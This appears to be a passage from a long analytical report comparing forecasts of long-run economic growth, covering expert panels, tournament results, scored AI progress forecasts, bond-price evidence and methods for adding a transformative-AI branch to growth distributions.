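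Some of Karger and Kuusela's respondents with high growth forecasts doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure after rapid progress. They wondered whether GDP would include production in space, or whether the United States would still exist. A respondent who expects changes that large but thinks statisticians will fail to record them could give the same growth forecast as one who expects AI to change very little.

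## How accurate such forecasters have been

Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2100 or 2300, so we can judge the forecasters only by how they did on questions that already have answers. None of those questions is quite the same as one about growth over centuries.

### Panels on test questions

RFF weighted its economists using Cooke's classical model, which has a long record in other fields. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 panels from after 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed a test of statistical accuracy that well-calibrated experts would fail only 5% of the time. The growth economists did better, with six of the nine who took RFF's test passing.

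A performance-weighted panel should do well on the questions used to set its weights, so a fair test uses questions that the analysts hold back. With ten questions, they calculate the weights from eight, score the combined forecast on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 possible pairs. On this test, performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 panels. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights winning in at least 42 panels would be about 2 in 10 million.

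The weighted panels' advantage over equal weights came from narrower ranges, not better accuracy. On the held-back questions, their average accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Losing some accuracy for narrower ranges is worthwhile for a climate analyst who needs a usable range, but less so for someone who wants to know how much probability belongs in the extreme tail.

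The results also support performance weighting as a method more than they support any particular set of weights. In a 2018 panel on ice sheets, the weights of seven experts ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three of the 16 questions the analysts held back.

None of this shows that experts can forecast accurately over centuries. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, note that researchers rarely get to observe the quantities a panel was set up to estimate, which is why they asked experts. Nearly all the validation therefore compares performance on some test questions with performance on others. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if the differences between experts came from something particular to the test questions, the results might not carry over to the questions the panel was set up to answer.

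They argue against this possibility with the shuffling test that RFF later used. In 20 of the 49 panels, the experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, whereas chance would produce two or three such panels. So some people are better than others at stating how uncertain they are. But one panel had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and questions like that are no more similar to forecasting income in 2200 than RFF's own were.

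### Growth forecasts that have come due

Few long-range growth forecasts have a known outcome, but William Nordhaus has checked one of his own. *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming* (Nordhaus, 2018) compares the 1992 version of his DICE model with the version from 25 years later. The 1992 version used data from the mid-1980s, so its figures for 2015 were forecasts about 30 years ahead. The figures for 2100 are forecasts in both versions. All figures are in 2010 dollars.

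| | 1992 version | Later version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP per person, 2015 | $11,293 | $14,183 (actual) | +26% |
| World output, 2015 | $77.6 trillion | $105.0 trillion (actual) | +35% |
| World GDP per person, 2100 | $22,272 | $73,367 | +229% |
| World output, 2100 | $218.5 trillion | $816.3 trillion | +274% |

At face value, the error for 2015 amounts to about 0.8 percentage points of annual growth in GDP per person. The true error was probably smaller, because the 1992 version converted incomes into dollars at market exchange rates, while the later version adjusts for what money buys in each country, which makes poor countries look richer.

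Comparing growth within each version avoids most of this problem. After 2015, GDP per person grows about 0.8% a year in the 1992 version and 1.8% in the later one. Nordhaus thus more than doubled his central forecast for this century, even though growth in the OECD had slowed between the two versions. He explains that early models, including his own, had a strong bias toward stagnation and assumed that productivity growth would fall sharply after 2025. The revision is about as large as one standard deviation of the uncertainty he now attaches to income in 2100. He estimated that uncertainty after making the revisions, however, so the comparison is less reassuring than it would otherwise be.

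Forecasts for the United States have mostly missed by less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics's *New economic projections* (1981) projected that total output would grow 2.5% to 3.9% a year in the 1980s, and it grew a little over 3%. A private projection put growth in the business economy at 4.0% a year for 1981–1990, and the actual rate was 3.2%. The larger errors happened when the trend changed. In the middle and late 1970s, forecasters assumed that productivity would keep rising as it had in the 1950s and 1960s, and their output forecasts were too high. In the late 1990s they made the opposite mistake, and their forecasts were too low.

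A forecast of a total can also be nearly right because errors in its parts cancel out. *An evaluation of BLS' projections of 1980 industry employment* (Tschetter, 1984) found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections from 1970, 1973 and 1976 all underestimated 1980 employment, even though their errors about the labor force and unemployment partly offset each other.

According to *Looking into the Future*, from Resources for the Future (RFF), the organization estimated in the early 1960s how large the US economy would be in 1980 and 2000, assuming that past trends would more or less continue and that there would be no major war. Such an estimate can prove accurate even if the forecaster has no ability to foresee breaks in the trend. RFF researcher Hans Landsberg later reviewed early postwar forecasts for 1975. In RFF's *Projections in Retrospect*, he lists the speed and direction of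 technological change among the things forecasters had found hard to foresee, and warns against relying on relationships just because they have been steady in the past.

Forecasters did worst on countries whose pattern of growth changed. Fogel writes in *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth after World War II* that economists had not foreseen the extraordinary growth of East and Southeast Asia. Those countries were catching up with the most advanced economies, and catch-up growth should be easier to predict than a new kind of growth in the most advanced economies.

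Forecasts for large economies, then, have normally been too high or too low by up to about one percentage point a year over periods of ten to thirty years. The 2018 survey's standard deviation of 1.1 points looks reasonable given that record. But the record can't be used to judge the survey's tails, because no forecast whose period has ended covered a time when frontier growth rose severalfold.

### Forecasts of AI progress

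Forecasts about AI can be checked much sooner. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. He found leaders of AI companies slightly too optimistic, because what they predicted for the next six months usually took between six and eighteen.

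| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
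| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress) | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

These six errors are related. Todd traces many of his own to a single question, whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last. Anyone who expected a return to the older, slower trend was wrong about nearly everything.

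Some forecasts for 2025 were fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath with an actual score of 40.7%, and finds only one clear underestimate, on a test of hacking skills. A forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence was somewhat too optimistic about that year's test scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Longer-range forecasts have been less accurate. In late 2025, the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although the set of problems was so small that this took only five correct answers.

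### The 2022 tournament

The same institute had run a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast dangers to humanity, argued in teams and revised their answers. They stopped on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

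| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters sometimes overestimated technological progress. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend either. A growth panel that mostly extends the trend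 is therefore using a method that matched or beat these forecasters over a few years.

One question was whether world output in any year before 2100 would exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth the same way, but with a threshold of 130%. Because a single year is enough, the question also covers short bursts of growth that the climate surveys could miss. This survey came closer than any other to covering AI and growth after 2050 together, though in separate questions.

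*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the median superforecaster gave such a year a 2.75% chance and the median expert 19%. The experts' figure is unstable. It fell to 10% in a survey just after the tournament, which more of them answered. Among AI specialists it fell from 25% to 5%, but only five of them answered the first time, compared with 23 the second. The superforecasters contradicted themselves slightly, giving such growth a 3.8% chance by 2070 but only 3% by 2100.

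Nobody can reward a forecaster today for being right about 2100, so for the distant questions the organizers rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. This partly answers Greenstone's complaint that experts on such panels have nothing at stake, but rewarding agreement may discourage people from stating unusual views.

The later survey also asked about AI that can cheaply replace human labor, or that transforms the world as much as such AI would. If growth above 15% would come only with AI of this kind, dividing the probability of that growth by the probability of the AI gives a rough estimate of the chance that the AI, once it exists, leads to such growth.

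| Group | Such AI by 2070 | Growth above 15% by 2070 | Implied chance of the growth, given the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% | 29% |
| All experts | 25% | 16% | 64% |
| AI specialists | 20% | 15% | 75% |

The superforecasters thus gave growth above 15% a low chance mostly because they doubted that the AI would arrive, and they have since done badly on questions of that kind. A superforecaster who now gave the AI a 50% chance of arriving, and kept the 29% chance of such growth if it does, would put the overall chance at about 15%. However, the institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on risks to 2100. We therefore can't use the resolved questions to judge whether the superforecasters or the experts are closer to the truth about the long run.

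### Too slow on AI, too low on growth?

People who underestimated AI are not necessarily underestimating growth. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that those who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, and that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

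Forecasters therefore predicted growth accurately even though they underestimated AI progress. If they had known in early 2025 how capable AI would be by late 2026, some would presumably have forecast faster growth and been wrong. This is a reason to lower estimates of how much a given advance in AI raises growth in the near term. It is much weaker evidence about 2050, because firms have had little time to reorganize around systems that are only months old.

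*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis for Open Philanthropy, found a similar split in an earlier set of forecasts. Participants in the contest, held on the forecasting site Metaculus, had underestimated progress on AI tests but overestimated other measures, including economic ones to a lesser extent.

Forecasters underestimated AI revenue, which seems to be counterevidence because revenue is an economic outcome. But $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of US GDP, so even a large error in forecasting AI revenue would be a tiny error in forecasting GDP. If that revenue doubled every year, it would equal about a tenth of today's US GDP after five years, and errors of the same proportion would then matter a great deal.

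The record justifies raising the probability of very capable AI. How much this raises a growth forecast depends on what the forecaster thinks such AI would do. For the economists surveyed in 2025 and 2026, the median forecast barely changes, while for the superforecasters of 2022, the chance of an extreme year rises about fourfold. Neither group's view of how such AI would affect growth has been tested.

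### What bond prices can add

Investors also forecast growth, and they lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or expect AI to kill everyone, so in either case borrowers would have to offer higher rates.

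The argument uses the same Ramsey formula that climate analysts use for discounting. With impatience of 1% a year and η equal to 1, growth of 1% implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies a rate of 31%. Stock prices are harder to interpret because faster growth raises future profits, but the higher interest rate makes those profits worth less today.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. These bonds pay a rate on top of inflation, so they provide a direct measure of real rates. Growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be faster when real rates were higher, but these periods overlap heavily, so the data contain few independent cases. Surveys of long-run expectations in 89 countries gave similar results.

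When the paper appeared in November 2023, real interest rates in advanced economies were near 2%. Investors evidently did not expect explosive growth, or extinction, before these bonds matured. Most of the AI progress in Todd's list came later, so we can't infer from those rates what investors expect now.

It also leaves room for a fair amount of doubt. Suppose income per person grows 1% a year for the next 20 years, but with some chance of a boom that raises growth to 30% a year in the second decade. The formula's assumptions then give these real rates on a 20-year bond.

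| Chance of the boom | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| Certain | 15.7% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth adds only half a percentage point to the real interest rate. After the boom, people are about fifteen times as rich as today, so the bond's payment is worth almost nothing to them. The possibility of a boom can therefore lower the bond's price by no more than the probability of the boom. Here it lowers the price by about 9%, spread over 20 years. Real rates often move by half a point within a year for unrelated reasons, so a low rate is good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth likely, but weak evidence that they give it less than a 10% chance.

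Chow and colleagues also discuss cases where interest rates might not rise. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar stays valuable however rich they become. If people care only about their income compared with everyone else's, a boom that lifts all incomes equally gives them no reason to save less. And if AI might make some people much poorer, saving to guard against that could push rates down even as average growth rises.

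Investors might also be wrong, and the argument requires them to anticipate the change even if households don't. The people who set bond prices in 2023 had much the same information as the forecasters who went on to underestimate AI, so bond prices are a less independent check on expert panels than they appear. The bonds that Chow and colleagues compare with growth also run for no more than 20 years, so their prices contain almost no information about growth after the middle of the century.

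## What the forecasts have in common and where they differ

Central forecasts of long-run growth range from 0.88% a year, in the finished RFF projections, to infinite output in 2047, in Roodman's equation. The gap exists partly because the forecasters disagree about the future, and partly because they answered different questions about different places, over periods of one to 280 years.

| Exercise | Date | Respondents or data | Growth of | Period | Median | Upper tail | AI mentioned? |
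|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues | 2014–2015 | 11 growth experts | World GDP per person | Average, 2010–2100 | 2.1% | 90th percentile about 3.5% | No |
| Rennert and colleagues | 2019–2020 | 10 economists | OECD GDP per person | Average, 2020–2300 | Under 2% | 99th percentile 4.4% | No |
| Müller and colleagues | 2019 | 113 countries, 1900–2017 | OECD GDP per person | Average over 100 years | 1.9% | 1-in-6 chance above 2.7% | No |
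| Roodman | 2020 | World output since 10,000 BCE | World GDP | Year by year | 30% a year by 2043 | Infinite output as early as 2031 | No |
| Davidson | 2021 | One analyst's judgment | World GDP | Any time before 2100 | None given | More than a 10% chance of growth above 30% | Yes |
| Tournament of 2022 | 2022 | Superforecasters and experts | World GDP | Any single year before 2100 | None asked for | Chance of growth above 15%: 2.75% (superforecasters), 19% (experts) | In separate questions |
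| Karger and Kuusela | 2025–2026 | 69 economists | US GDP | Average, 2045–2049 | 2.5% overall, 3.5% if AI progress is rapid | 90th percentile 5.0% overall, 7.0% if rapid | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Summer 2026 | Panel of AI experts and economists | GDP of advanced economies | 2050 | 5% if rapid | 90th percentile 10% if rapid | Yes |

The 90th percentile for the 2018 survey comes from its published bell curve. Rennert and colleagues showed the median forecast of each economist on their panel only as a dot on a chart, but most of these medians were below the growth rate of the past hundred years, which was about 2% a year in the OECD.

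The panels largely agree on median growth. Whenever people gave an overall forecast, with no assumption about AI, the group's median stayed within about a percentage point of 2%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the panels were independent. The organizers of all three surveys that produced overall forecasts showed respondents the growth record of recent decades. Some of the same people also worked on more than one of the projects. Charles Jones answered the RFF survey, built the weak-links model with Tonetti and co-wrote Anthropic's scenarios. James Stock helped create the statistical model and then advised RFF on trimming the model's extremes.

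### Which numbers can be compared

The closest match is between the 2018 survey and the world forecast by Müller and colleagues, since both describe average growth in world GDP per person over roughly a century. The survey's published curve puts two-thirds of its probability between 1.0% and 3.2%, and the model's 67% interval runs from 1.06% to 2.96%. The distribution from eleven growth experts is thus nearly the same as that from a model that uses only the record since 1900. If the experts had given much weight to a new kind of growth, their upper end should have been well above the model's, but it is only about 0.2 percentage points higher. The gap may be this small partly because averaging the experts' percentiles narrowed their range.

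The forecasts cover different regions, and some are for total GDP while others are for GDP per person, but these differences are small enough to adjust for. In the statistical model, median growth over a century is less than 0.2 percentage points higher for the world than for the frontier. The US forecasts for the late 2040s are for total GDP, but if the population is barely growing by then, GDP per person will grow at almost the same rate.

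The different lengths of the forecast periods are a bigger obstacle to comparison. The economists surveyed by Karger and Kuusela gave an overall 90th percentile of 5.0% for 2045–2049, against 3.5% in the 2018 survey. The higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that economists have become far more open to fast growth, because a five-year average varies much more than a ninety-year one. The statistical model estimates that short-lived noise has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points in a single year, which falls to 1.5 points in a five-year average if the years are independent. With a median of 2.5%, this noise alone would put the 90th percentile at 4.4%. The data behind the estimate include two world wars and the Great Depression, so it may be too large for a calmer period, but much of the gap between 2.5% and 5.0% probably still reflects the short period. The 90th percentile of 7.0% for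 rapid AI progress is harder to explain this way, because the same noise around a median of 3.5% reaches only 5.4%.

Forecasting a single extreme year is also different from forecasting average growth over decades. One year of 15% growth raises an 80-year average from 2% to less than 2.2%, so an expert in the 2022 tournament who gave such a year a 19% chance could have agreed with every percentile in the 2018 survey.

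Percentiles from a model also mean something different from percentiles given by a person. The 95% range from Roodman's model for the date of infinite output, 2031 to 2063, covers random shocks and imprecise estimates, but not the chance that the equation is wrong. An economist's 95th percentile should account for that chance too. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, so his own percentiles would be very different from the model's.

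### What a long average hides

The RFF panel's 99th percentile for average growth to 2300 was 4.4% a year, which is high enough to include a boom far beyond anything on record. If income per person grew 30% a year for twenty years and 2% a year for the other 260, it would multiply by about 190 during the boom and by about 172 in the rest of the period. That is a roughly 33,000-fold increase, but growth over the full 280 years would average only 3.8% a year.

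If the boom comes before 2100, growth to 2100 averages about 8.4% a year. Twenty years at 30% raise income as much as 265 years at 2%, so the boom raises the average much more over 80 years than over 280. An economist who expects this boom and one who expects steady growth of 3.8% would both forecast average growth of 3.8% to 2300, but their forecasts to 2100 would be 8.4% and 3.8%.

Rennert and colleagues drew each economist's percentiles as a bar on a chart whose scale ends at 6%. The table compares a boom with that 6% figure at each of the survey's four dates, assuming that the boom is over by then and that growth is 2% in all other years.

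| Average from 2020 to | With twenty years of 30% growth | Years of 30% growth needed for an average of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 19.9% | 5 |
| 2100 | 8.4% | 13 |
| 2200 | 4.8% | 29 |
| 2300 | 3.8% | 44 |

If no bar runs off the top of the chart, none of the economists shown gave more than a 1% chance to average growth above 6% at any date. Each would then have given at most a 1% chance to more than about 13 years of 30% growth before 2100, or more than about five before 2050. The limit from the 2300 forecasts alone would have been 44 years. Assuming growth of 1% in ordinary years would raise the limit for 2100 to about 15 years.

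The chart is in one way stronger evidence than the combined forecast, because it shows individual answers. The combined forecast gives no weight to three economists because of their test scores, so its 99th percentile does not reflect their answers. Rennert and colleagues write that the panel regarded sustained growth above 4% as "highly unlikely but not impossible". For the years to 2100, that seems to have been true of nearly everyone on the panel, apart from the economist whose answers the team dropped. However, these answers date from 2020 at the latest.

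### Multiplying forecasts from two panels

Unlikely booms can go missing from an overall forecast too, but conditional forecasts make it possible to calculate their chance. If p is the chance of rapid AI progress, q the chance of very fast growth given that progress, and r the chance of such growth otherwise, then

overall chance = p × q + (1 − p) × r

Karger and Kuusela's economists gave rapid progress an average chance of 14%. Assuming rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's summer panel gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10% in 2050. Multiplying these two probabilities gives 1.4%.

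This is only the contribution from rapid progress, and the figures come from two panels with different members. Using the second panel's own 20% for rapid progress gives the 2% mentioned earlier. The growth forecast covers a single year in advanced economies, so the chance of such growth at some point this century is higher.

Ignoring the other scenarios means setting r, the chance under those scenarios, to zero. Because they have a combined probability of 86%, an r of just 1% would raise the overall chance from 1.4% to about 2.3%. An r of 1% is plausible, since AI that falls short of the rapid scenario's description in 2030 could still meet it in 2035.

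Multiplying two group figures can also understate the chance of both events when the same people give high answers to both questions. Suppose one forecaster gives rapid progress a 24% chance and, if that happens, very fast growth an 18% chance, while another gives 4% and 2%. The averages are 14% and 10%, and their product is 1.4%. But the first forecaster's chance of both is 4.3% and the second's is 0.1%, which average 2.2%.

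Karger and Kuusela's survey allows a rough check, because the same people answered both kinds of question. For growth above 10% in 2045–2049, the economists' figures multiply to 0.7%, which is consistent with their pooled overall forecast of 0.9%. The AI specialists' figures are inconsistent, because they multiply to 1.7%, which is higher than their overall forecast of 1.4%. The superforecasters' answers have the same kind of mismatch. Products of this kind are precise enough to distinguish 1% from 10%, but not 1.4% from 2%.

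### Adding an AI branch to an old forecast

An analyst can apply the same formula to whole distributions. One distribution describes growth without a transformation and can come from one of the older surveys. The other describes growth with transformative AI and has to be estimated separately. The analyst then weights each distribution by the probability of its scenario.

In the following example, the branch without a transformation is the published curve from the 2018 survey. The AI branch is invented. It has a probability of 20%, and its average growth to 2100 is centered on 4% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

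| Average growth to 2100 | 2018 survey's curve | AI branch | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| 90th percentile | 3.5% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| 99th percentile | 4.7% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
| Chance of more than 5% | 0.4% | 31% | 6.5% |

The AI branch raises the median by only 0.2 percentage points but makes average growth above 5% about fifteen times as likely, so two panels could report almost the same median while holding very different views about AI. The analyst has to average probabilities, as in the table. Averaging the two 99th percentiles with the same weights would give only 5.5%.

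Adding an AI branch to these forecasts risks counting AI twice, because the RFF panel's distribution already allows for some rapid technological progress, and the 2018 panel's may too. If a panel had already given the AI branch a weight of q, adding the branch again with weight p gives it a total weight of p + (1 − p)q. With p at 20% and q at 10%, AI gets 28% of the probability instead of 20%.

The old distribution limits how large q can be. A panel that gave this AI branch a weight of 10% would have put at least a 3.1% probability on average growth above 5%. The probability on the 2018 curve is only 0.4%, so q can be at most about 1.4%. Even if all of that 0.4% came from AI, removing it would lower the mixture's chance of such growth only from 6.5% to 6.2%.

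That reassurance depends on the thin tail of the published curve. Averaging the experts' probabilities, as Cooke recommends, puts 4.7% of the distribution above 5%, and q could then be as high as 15%. The RFF survey is safer here because its economists stated their 99th percentiles directly. The panel put a 1% probability on average growth above 4.4% to 2300, so double counting can add at most one percentage point to the chance of such growth.

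The size of the problem in the middle of the distribution depends on how the analyst defines the branches. Modest gains from AI belong in the old forecast if it represents a future with useful but not transformative AI, but not if it represents one in which AI stalls. Suppose the 2018 panel had attributed 0.3 percentage points of its median to AI. Removing them would lower the mixture's median from 2.3% to 2.0%, a larger change than adding the AI branch made.

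A new survey could avoid this by asking about each branch separately, as RFF's researchers did in their emissions survey. They asked ten experts for percentiles of carbon dioxide emissions along five paths of income per person. Rennert and colleagues then turned each expert's answers into 100 to 1,000 simulated futures, showed the expert the resulting emissions and temperatures, and let the expert revise the answers. Growth economists could similarly give percentiles of growth for several descriptions of AI with dates attached, and see what income each answer implied before settling on it.

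### Scenarios instead of probabilities

A more radical objection is that nobody knows enough about growth over centuries to assign probabilities to different outcomes. On this view, a 99th percentile for 2300 is false precision, and analysts would do better to describe several possible futures and ask how a policy would fare in each.

Recent forecasts of AI lend this some support. Their dates have shifted so much that a probability that depends on them can't be very stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two large surveys of AI experts held a year apart. From the first survey to the second, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer, to 2047, and the date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116.

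Scenarios can also include causes that standard forecasts leave out. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of AI gradually eroding what people collectively know, which calculations based on the tasks AI can do today would miss. It recommends using scenarios alongside point forecasts, partly because if-then statements are harder to turn into slogans.

People who use scenarios tend to supply the missing probabilities themselves. Climate researchers rely on the shared socioeconomic pathways, five storylines about population, income and emissions. Their creators warned against treating them as probabilities, but Rennert and colleagues note that modelers often read them as a range of uncertainty. One of the five has a world population in 2300 near the 99th percentile of RFF's projections, so a user who treats the five as equally likely gives a roughly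 1-in-100 outcome the same weight as the others.

Weighting scenarios equally would be stranger with AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* has five scenarios, ranging from a modest boost to GDP to human extinction. Equal weights, which the US working group gave its five climate scenarios, would put the chance of extinction at 20%, though nobody had argued for that figure.

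A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that governments can't avoid betting on a forecast, because they are already writing budgets and setting pension obligations. If they borrow against an AI boom that never comes, they risk a debt crisis. If they plan for modest growth and AI transforms the economy, they may face mass unemployment with systems built for ordinary recessions.

Suppose a government could spend $10 billion now on a program that would save $200 billion if AI displaced workers rapidly and nothing otherwise. If the government weighs costs against expected benefits, it should reject the program only if the chance of rapid displacement is below 5%. Officials who reject it without estimating that chance are still acting as if it were below 5%.

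Defenders of scenarios reply that a government could choose the policy with the least bad worst case, which requires no probabilities. But someone must still choose which scenarios to consider, and leaving one out has the same effect as calling it impossible. If extinction is included, the rule might favor almost any measure that made it less likely, whatever the measure's other effects, so most governments would want to know how likely extinction was before following the rule.

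Probabilities can be useful without being precise. In the example, officials only need to know whether the chance is above or below 5%, so an estimate of "between 10% and 40%" is as good as an exact figure. If the estimate is "between 1% and 30%", they can't tell, and it makes sense to look for cheaper measures that help in either case. Scenarios are useful for finding such measures, and rough probabilities are useful for deciding how much to spend on them.

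AI Frontiers also warns against averaging the extreme forecasts. Halfway between 0.1 and 30 percentage points of extra growth a year is about 15, which neither side expects. A two-branch forecast avoids this by keeping both possibilities and their consequences separate. The commentary suggests that governments instead monitor wages, AI adoption in fields such as health care, and research productivity, and adapt as the evidence comes in. Such data could show which branch the economy is on, but officials would still have to decide in advance how much evidence should trigger spending, and that decision depends on how likely they think each branch is.
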